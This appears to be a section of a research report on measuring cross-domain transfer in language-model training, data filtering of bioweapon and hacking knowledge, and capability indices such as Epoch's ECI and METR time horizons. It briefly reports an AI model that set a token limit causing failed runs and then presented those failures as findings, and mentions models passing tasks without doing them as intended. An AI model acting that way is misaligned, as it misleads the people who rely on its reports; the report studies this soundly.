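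Researchers disagree about which domain is best to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful of their six training domains. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports improvements for nine of 12 pairs of domains, and the strongest results came from training on mathematics. This raised scores in every other domain, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. The two papers measured transfer to different domains, and a training domain that helps little with tables and simulation may help more with general reasoning.

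Yang and colleagues also estimated transfer without running a test in the target domain. At each step, a training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error. For a small step on domain A:

**change in error on B ≈ −step size × (A's gradient · B's gradient)**

The dot product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. If the total is positive, training on A and training on B would change the weights in similar directions, so a step on A also reduces the error on B. Training already computes these gradients, so the method added less than 1% to the running time. Yang and colleagues used it to decide which domain to train on next, and raised the average scores of two small models by 1.6 and 1.8 points over the best alternative schedule.

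The estimate misses some transfer. The schedule gave mathematics and code less time because their gradients matched those of other domains poorly. Even so, the models' scores in both subjects tended to be higher than under random scheduling.

### Forward and backward transfer

Developers train models in stages, and a later stage can improve or reduce the performance gained in an earlier one. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) defined a measure for each direction of transfer. For example, a developer could train a model on algebra, then code, then law, and test it on all three subjects after each stage.

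| After training on | Algebra | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Algebra | 60 | 36 | 50 |
| Algebra, code | 57 | 55 | 51 |
| Algebra, code, law | 54 | 52 | 65 |

Forward transfer is the benefit that earlier stages bring to a subject before the model trains on it:

**forward transfer = average of (score just before training on a subject − score of the untrained model)**

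It is 36 − 30 = 6 for code and 51 − 50 = 1 for law, an average of 3.5. Backward transfer is the effect of later stages on subjects that the model has already covered:

**backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after training on a subject)**

It is 54 − 60 = −6 for algebra and 52 − 55 = −3 for code, an average of −4.5. A negative value means forgetting. From the final scores alone, a reader would see that all three subjects improved, but not that algebra had been 6 points higher.

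Each row of the table describes one snapshot, so a developer that keeps its snapshots can calculate both measures without further training. But the measures do not separate the contributions of individual stages. The extra point in law could come from algebra, code or chance, and finding out which would require training in a different order.

### How much data is transfer worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer as an amount of data. They pre-trained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with networks of the same size that trained on Python alone. Suppose a pre-trained network reaches a certain prediction error after 10 million characters of Python, and a network without pre-training needs 50 million. The English text was then worth 40 million characters of Python. When Python data was scarce,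 this quantity followed a power law:

**effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (number of weights)^β**

The constant k depends on the two domains. For transfer from English to Python, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38, so ten times more Python data multiplies the transferred amount by 10^0.18, or 1.5, while a network ten times larger multiplies it by 10^0.38, or 2.4. Making the network ten times larger therefore increases the transferred amount about as much as collecting 100 times more Python data.

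The formula also explains why transfer matters most when data in the target domain is scarce. In the example, pre-training supplies 40 of the 50 million effective characters, or 80%. With 100 million characters of real Python, it supplies about 61 of 161 million, or 38%. With enough Python, pre-training could hurt small networks, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification.

The law describes prediction error in one target domain, and a lower error doesn't translate directly into more working programs. It also concerns pre-training followed by fine-tuning, but recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, where the advantage of size is less clear. *Breaking Barriers* compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that the larger models' gains were, if anything, more concentrated in the domain they had trained on.

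### From mathematics to code, law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* concludes from two studies that reinforcement learning transfers between mathematics and code but little to less structured domains. In the observational study, the researchers used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with the models they were trained from. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains that the training covered and fell by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere.

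Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domain they were trained in, so they had no gain to transfer. Three models lost more than 20 points in other domains, while one gained 24. The developers also used different data, methods and starting models, any of which could explain a particular result.

The controlled study removed these differences. The researchers trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one on mathematics, one on code and one on a mixture of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. It improved at programming but got worse on a group of tests that includes medicine, law and finance. The code copy also got worse on those tests. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse in its own domain.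 A transfer ratio into that domain would be meaningless because its denominator would be negative.

Repeating the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a milder result. Scores rose by 6.5 points on mathematics and by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. The researchers also found that the gap between the two kinds of gain widened as training went on, so an experiment that stops early may overstate how evenly the benefits spread.

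Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it only on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, or supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate worked solutions from a bigger model. Its average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning, but the two methods had very different effects in other domains.

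| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Huan and colleagues summarised such results with a Transferability Index:

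**Transferability Index = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics × 100**

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score. Unlike the transfer ratio, the index doesn't use a copy of the model trained on the other domain, so it can't show how much of the achievable improvement transferred. Reinforcement learning's index score of 79.6 on other reasoning tests therefore doesn't show that most of the improvement in mathematics carried over.

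Nearly all of that figure comes from ACPBench, where the relative gain exceeds 500% because the starting score was only 10.7%. The other three reasoning tests gained between 7% and 37%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and recorded 54.3%. With that starting score, the index drops from about 80 to about 14, so the transfer is still positive but much weaker. Different prompts or grading rules probably caused the gap between the two baselines. If so, much of the apparent progress in planning came from better elicitation.

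### The same training, two models

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' data. These are some of the models' scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
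| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Qwen's results fit Huan and colleagues' account fairly well, while Gemma's look more like those of the models in *Breaking Barriers*. However, Google had already tuned this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only been pre-trained, so almost any training might have taught Qwen to answer questions more reliably. Gemma also gained just 2 points on MATH500, so it had little mathematical improvement to transfer.

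The paper explains the opposite changes in performance with a simple theory, in which a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked on the training problems and suppresses the rest, but keeps the model's relative preferences among the strategies that remain. Suppose a model facing a planning problem works backwards 20% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and searches every possibility 50% of the time. If training on mathematics eliminates the search, the other two strategies rise to 40% and 60%. The model's success rate then doubles from 20% to 40% if only working backwards solves the planning problem, but falls from 50% to zero if only searching does. The same training could have the opposite effect on a model with different initial preferences.

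Samples of Qwen's reasoning are consistent with this. The model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before training and 2.66 afterwards, counted over equal numbers of answers. About 13% of its answers after training used an approach absent from 16 attempts at the same question before training. This doesn't prove that the model learned new approaches, because 16 attempts can easily miss a rarely used one.

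The direction of transfer can depend on how many attempts a model gets. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, mathematics training lowered Gemma's success rate on a single attempt from 9.1% to 7.3%, but raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 16% to 30%. An ordinary benchmark, which scores single attempts, would not show this gain, but it would help a user who can generate many answers and recognise a correct one.

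None of the experiments in this comparison used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and there appears to be no public transfer matrix for a frontier model.

### Transfer or better elicitation?

Several experiments found that training on other material improved performance in mathematics. Yin and colleagues trained on chat requests, and *Breaking Barriers* used a mixture of other subjects. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal work, reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone unexpectedly improved general reasoning, and attributes this to the logic that the subjects share.

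The gains may instead come from drawing out skills the models already had. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards that were random, or known to be wrong, still improved models' mathematics. The effect was often strong in Qwen models, which most of the experiments here used, and much weaker in other families. Random rewards carry no information about law or conversation, so any gain from them must come from existing skill.

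An evaluator can test for this by adding a fourth copy that trains on domain A with random rewards. This copy serves the same purpose as an active control group in studies of people. If it improves on B as much as the copy with real rewards, learning to solve A's problems contributed nothing to the improvement. Repeating the experiment with a second family of models would be another useful check.

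Poor elicitation can also exaggerate forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both models scored 0% on HaluEval after learning to imitate worked solutions. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing should score about 50%. The models had probably stopped answering in a form that the grader accepted. That would be a problem for users, but a few examples in the prompt might fix it, whereas they would not restore lost knowledge.

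This complicates the common claim that reinforcement learning transfers and imitation does not, but some evidence for the claim avoids the problem. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to disprove false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's scores on four other mathematics benchmarks improved with the reinforcement stage but not with the imitation stage, although the training included no answer formats from those benchmarks. This is near transfer, since every test was mathematical.

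Training a model to imitate target answers can also improve its performance in another domain. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models to estimate uncertain quantities, such as a player's strength given a few match results. They calculated the target answers with programs that represent the probabilities explicitly. Models trained only on sports also made more accurate estimates about healthcare. The healthcare questions had the same layout and a similar underlying structure, which probably made the transfer easier.

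*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a teacher model trains a student model by guiding the student's own answers. Training on code or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, but changing the teacher made a larger difference than changing the subject of the questions. A teacher that is good at mathematics apparently passes on some of that ability while commenting on code, so training on a dataset labelled "code" may also teach the student a good deal of mathematics. To isolate the effect of the subject, an evaluator has to keep the teacher the same or do without one.

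### Taking data out

An evaluator can also test transfer by removing data, training one model on everything and another on everything except domain B. Any ability in B that the second model has must come from the remaining data. Removing data can show a different effect from adding it, because different sources can teach the same skill. If a model could learn to find software flaws from either attack guides or published repairs, removing the guides would change little, even though the guides alone would have taught it a lot.

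In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on either the full data or a filtered version. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords. The stricter filter removed all of the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some of them in the final stage of training. The test questions covered harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a separate version that hid the options from the model.

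Filtered models scored near chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The 92% of documents left after filtering evidently supplied few of the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also suppressed the knowledge in a model trained on the full data, which helps distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. They used circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of the topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, which shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not bring out the knowledge in the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on relevant biology for much longer, through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens.

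Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was far easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test was closer to retrieval than to learning a procedure from a manual. Still, scores without documents would greatly understate how well the filtered models could answer questions for a user who had the right papers. Circuit breaking impaired answers even when the abstract was present, but no defence worked against fine-tuning and the abstract together.

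### Moonshot's filtered model

By contrast, a model in one industry case kept much of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The model kept 48 of the 57.5 points by which the unfiltered version had beaten its predecessor, or 83%. Removing the material Moonshot identified was not enough to make the model a weak hacker, as one would expect if much of hacking consists of general programming skill.

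But the 83% does not measure transfer from programming. Some attack material may have slipped through the filter, and ordinary text about security, such as descriptions of repaired flaws, teaches some of the same things. If Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, the model could have learned about attacks during pre-training. The predecessor is also a poor baseline because it differed in much more than its cyberattack data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, was well behind leading American models when British and American government institutes tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. General improvements since then could account for many of the 48 points.

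A proper test would need a third model, trained like K3.1 Pro but without the extra programming data. If its hacking score fell much further, programming would be the likely source.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may reflect the difference between facts and skills. A model can't use general knowledge of biology to work out which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, but it may be able to use general knowledge of software to work out how to exploit a flaw. The two cases also differ in model size, filters and type of test, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, filtering will protect best against dangers that depend on specific facts. A developer that filters attack techniques out of the training data should still expect a strong programming model to pass hacking tests.

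### What access would be enough?

Outsiders can run these experiments on open models but rarely on closed ones. They can't copy the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't train one copy on mathematics and leave another unchanged. Secret training data is another obstacle. *Breaking Barriers* could include only models whose developers had disclosed their reinforcement-learning data. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

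Evaluators can measure the effect of added data without holding the weights. They need a service that trains copies of a model from one fixed snapshot, with identical settings, on data they supply, and lets them query each copy. The service would have to let them choose the rewards, so that they could train one copy with random rewards. They also need a way to search the earlier training data for material on the target domain, which a developer could offer without releasing the data.

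Evaluators could calculate forward and backward transfer for training that has already happened if they had the developer's snapshots and a description of what each training stage contained.

Removing a domain from the training data is the hardest case to test, because pre-training a frontier model twice would cost far too much. A developer could instead train pairs of small models on its own data, one with the domain and one without. Evaluators would need to question both models in each pair, with and without documents in the prompt, and to inspect samples of what the filter removed and kept. If the scaling law for transfer holds here, larger models get more out of the remaining data, so a small pair would underestimate how much ability survives in the full-sized model. Training pairs at several sizes would show whether the share that survives grows with model size.

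## Can test scores predict performance on tasks nobody tested?

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still give it many tasks and look for a pattern in its scores. If the pattern is regular enough, the evaluator can use it to predict how the model will do on tasks it has never attempted. These predictions might show what users will be able to do with the model, though they won't reveal which part of the training produced an ability.

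### One ability, many difficulties

The simplest method gives each model a single ability and each test a difficulty, both on the same scale. It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses this version:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row of the table applies the formula to 174, Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Fable 5.2's ability.

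| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Suppose a model scored 72% on ARC-AGI and has not been tested on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Solving the formula for ability gives 145.4 + ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21, or about 150. With WeirdML's slope, an ability of 150 predicts a score of 59%. A real estimate would use several benchmarks, because a single score may reflect luck.

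The prediction requires WeirdML's difficulty and slope, which Epoch AI estimates from other models' scores. The method can therefore fill in a model's missing score, but it can't predict performance on a test that no model has taken.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis doesn't assume that one ability is enough. The analyst starts with many models' scores on many tests, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow a factor. If there is only one factor, then:

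**correlation between two tests = first test's loading × second test's loading**

If a single factor explains the correlations between tests, an algebra test with a loading of 0.9 and a chemistry test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, one factor isn't enough, and the analyst might add a second for technical subjects. The analyst can then use a model's position on each factor to predict its score on any test whose loadings are known.

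Item response theory can also estimate several abilities for each model. One such method, fitted to results from 65 AI models, predicted performance on 112 held-out benchmark tasks with an average error of less than 7%.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) objects that the factors are hard to interpret and depend on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes. It cites two studies of language models, a few months apart, that found different factors. Factors stay fairly stable in human populations because those populations change slowly, but developers replace their models several times a year.

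### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the one-ability formula to a large collection of published and in-house results to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations, so the formula had to connect models that often had few benchmarks in common. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 41 benchmarks. The scale has no maximum and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record with a score of 174.

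Ho and colleagues compared the scores calculated from the formula with the actual ones. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But it had been fitted to these same scores, so the figures don't show how well it would predict new ones.

A second check comes closer to testing prediction. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to relate ability to time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than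 assuming every model had the average horizon. Combining many tests seems to help, although METR's tasks are mostly software problems that can be graded automatically, much like the benchmarks in the index.

The largest errors suggest that one number isn't enough to predict a model's score on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several Claude models scored lower than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to score higher than expected. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

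The overall index can also fail to predict which of two newer models is better at software. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on an index of software benchmarks alone. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model built for virology could therefore look harmless on the index.

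### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon also comes from a logistic curve, but it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. This allows predictions of success on tasks no model has attempted, as long as someone can time a person doing them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

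GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Predicting a 50% success rate is about right for the group but badly wrong for most individual tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so a forecast that treats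 the two increases as equal can be inaccurate.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The tasks that GPT-5 always solves and those it always fails take people about the same time, so they must differ in some other way. Zhou and colleagues try to capture such differences by rating each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand of that kind, to "5+".

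Each model gets an ability score on each of the same 18 scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this. Comparing the scales one by one also shows why the model is likely to fail, which a single index does not.

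Hiring people to rate thousands of questions is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them using written rubrics with three example questions per level. They applied the method to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus ratings of five people.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions whose highest demand is on that scale and plot the model's success rate at each demand level. They then fit a logistic curve, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural-science knowledge is 4.3. Its average score on the questions used for this estimate is 62%. Adding many copies of the level-5 questions would push that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would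 not change. Adding new models to the comparison wouldn't change the ability either, though it can change factors.

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each AI model. Each statistical model estimates the probability of success on a question from its 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this method with predictors that use the question's text, and tested them all on 15 language models.

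On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings separated likely successes from likely failures about as well as the best alternative, and they gave more accurate probabilities. For instance, among questions given an 80% chance of success, the share the model answered correctly was closer to 80%. When Zhou and colleagues held out entire tasks or benchmarks, the ratings did substantially better than the best text-based predictor and much better than the model's average score.

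This is the best evidence here that test scores can predict performance on new tests, but all 20 benchmarks consist of text questions, with no long projects and few social or spatial tasks, so even a held-out benchmark is fairly familiar. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest models of late 2026 may exceed level 5 on many scales. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions could be less accurate if a model's abilities are far above the demands of the test questions. Finer levels at the top would help, but GPT-4o might not apply them reliably.

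The ratings also give limited information about learning. One scale covers "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", but its ratings overlap heavily with those for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking. In existing benchmarks, questions that require learning usually require a lot of reasoning too, so the two abilities are hard to estimate separately.

### The index and real work

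Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of the ECI, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The benchmarks in the index evidently didn't capture everything that this work requires.

In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) tested models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement.

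The index still has some use despite these failures, since the two leaders in October were also the top two models on the ECI at the time. But it doesn't specify what score a model needs to replace an employee, and nobody could work that out from benchmarks alone. Epoch AI had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make models look unable to do the job.

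AI agents' performance on paid work can change quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

The one-ability formula could not have given a useful forecast of this rise. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, and a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article puts its score at 1.7%. To forecast the score of a model with an ability of 174, an evaluator in 2025 would have needed the benchmark's slope. WeirdML's slope would give a forecast of 11%, and ARC-AGI's would give 73%. When every model scores near zero, the results barely constrain the slope. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason.

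The formula does better once some models reach the middle of the curve. The scores of GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 give a slope of about 0.15, which predicts 17% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the reported 21%. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models, possibly run with different harnesses, but it suggests that a capability index estimates scores better between known results than beyond them.

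Extrapolation can also overestimate performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, so the ratios don't measure the error precisely, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain a factor of 33.

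Tests of how well models handle new problems may not predict practical performance either. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with results from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher ARC scores were not necessarily more popular. Votes also depend on style, which may explain part of the mismatch. Dhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch on some practical tasks. They argue that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of looking for a single underlying intelligence.

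### Why measurement is getting harder

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is the length of the tasks. In May, METR had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks that the model often fails, and for the strongest models those tasks are now very long. Timing a skilled professional on a three-week task takes three weeks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more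 open-ended ones.

Open-ended work is harder to grade. METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, and a program could check whether a model had succeeded. METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that models' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole. In the November update, models kept improving exponentially on some checkable tasks but were weaker where judgement mattered. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

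Models can also pass a task without doing it as intended. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. With these checks and repairs to faulty tasks, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a new model may be available to customers before anyone knows its time horizon.

### Correlation without transfer

Scores in mathematics and law can rise together without any transfer, because developers who build larger models usually add data on both subjects. The invented models below show how this can lead to a wrong prediction. Each starts at 30% in both subjects and gains 10 points in a subject for every unit of training in it. Training in one subject has no effect on the other.

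| Model | Mathematics training | Law training | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 unit | 1 unit | 40% | 40% |
| Medium | 2 units | 2 units | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 4 units | 4 units | 70% | 70% |
| Specialist | 4 units | 1 unit | 70% | 40% |

Among the first three models, the two scores correlate perfectly. An evaluator who had seen only these models' scores would predict that the specialist scores 70% in law, which is 30 points too high.

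Transfer can also exist without a positive correlation between scores. Suppose every model starts at 30% in both mathematics and law and gets four units of training, each of which adds 10 points in its own subject and 3 in the other. A model trained only on mathematics scores 70% in mathematics and 42% in law. A model trained only on law has the reverse, and one that divides its training equally scores 56% in both. Across these models, the correlation between the two scores is perfectly negative, even though training in either subject raises scores in both.

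Comparing models of the same size or training compute solves only part of the problem. Two developers with equal budgets may both have bought legal documents and mathematics problems because customers wanted both. Only controlled training experiments can separate transfer from the effects of these choices.

For prediction, the cause of a correlation matters little until developers change how they train their models. For example, predictions based on the *Deep Ignorance* models' scores in other subjects would have been far too high for the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out of the training data. If a developer quietly added a large amount of virology data, predictions of the model's virology performance could be too low, which is more dangerous because its other scores would not reveal the added ability.

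### What a fair test would hold out

A prediction method can look accurate because the results it has to predict closely resemble the ones it was given. Holding out more of the results makes the test harder.

| Held out | What accurate predictions would show |
|---|---|
| Questions from familiar benchmarks | The method can fill in missing results |
| Entire benchmarks | It works on new tests of a familiar kind |
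| An entire domain, such as law | It works on a new kind of task |
| Later models and all models from one developer | It still works when training methods change |
| Runs with new documents, tools or practice | It allows for what models learn after release |

Zhou and colleagues ran the test in the second row. Ho and colleagues held out some models when they predicted time horizons, but chose them at random, so the data used to fit the formula could include models released later than those it had to predict. For safety, the test should combine the last three rows, because the worrying case is a new model that a user has equipped for an unfamiliar kind of task. The data used to make the predictions must also exclude tasks from the held-out domain that appear under other names. For example, removing a benchmark called "law" achieves little if a business test still contains questions about contracts.

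The evaluator should publish the predictions before anyone runs the test, and grade them with a measure that rewards honest probabilities. One is the Brier score:

**Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where success counts as 1 and failure as 0**

A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, where lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25, so a method must score below that to be useful. A harder baseline is to predict each model's average score for every new task. If an index or a set of 18 ratings can't beat that baseline on a held-out domain, it has not captured anything that carries over.

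An average score can still hide the errors that matter most. If a method predicts a 5% chance of success on each of 20 dangerous tasks and the model completes four, the method's Brier score is 0.18, better than guessing 50% every time. But the method led the evaluator to expect only one success, so a fair test should also measure how often models do much better than predicted.

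## How should evaluators allow for uses they did not foresee?

An evaluator can predict a model's score on a new task only after someone has described the task. Evaluators choose tests before release based on the uses they have imagined, but users later bring other tasks, along with their own documents, tools and training data. Many of the surprises are harmless or welcome, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to allow for the harmful ones.

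### Why a longer list is not enough

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which a developer can release a model with a dangerous ability without knowing that the ability exists. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can improve abruptly, so the average doesn't show what the next model will be able to do. There are too many possible tasks to test them all, and fine-tuning, new prompts and new tools add abilities after testing ends. The paper concludes that rules for a few sensitive industries would not be enough, because nobody can predict which users will find a dangerous ability.

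The claim about abrupt improvement is the weakest part of this argument. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that it is debated, and Lu and colleagues attributed most such jumps to in-context learning. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because an ability that improves gradually will also go unnoticed if no test covers it.

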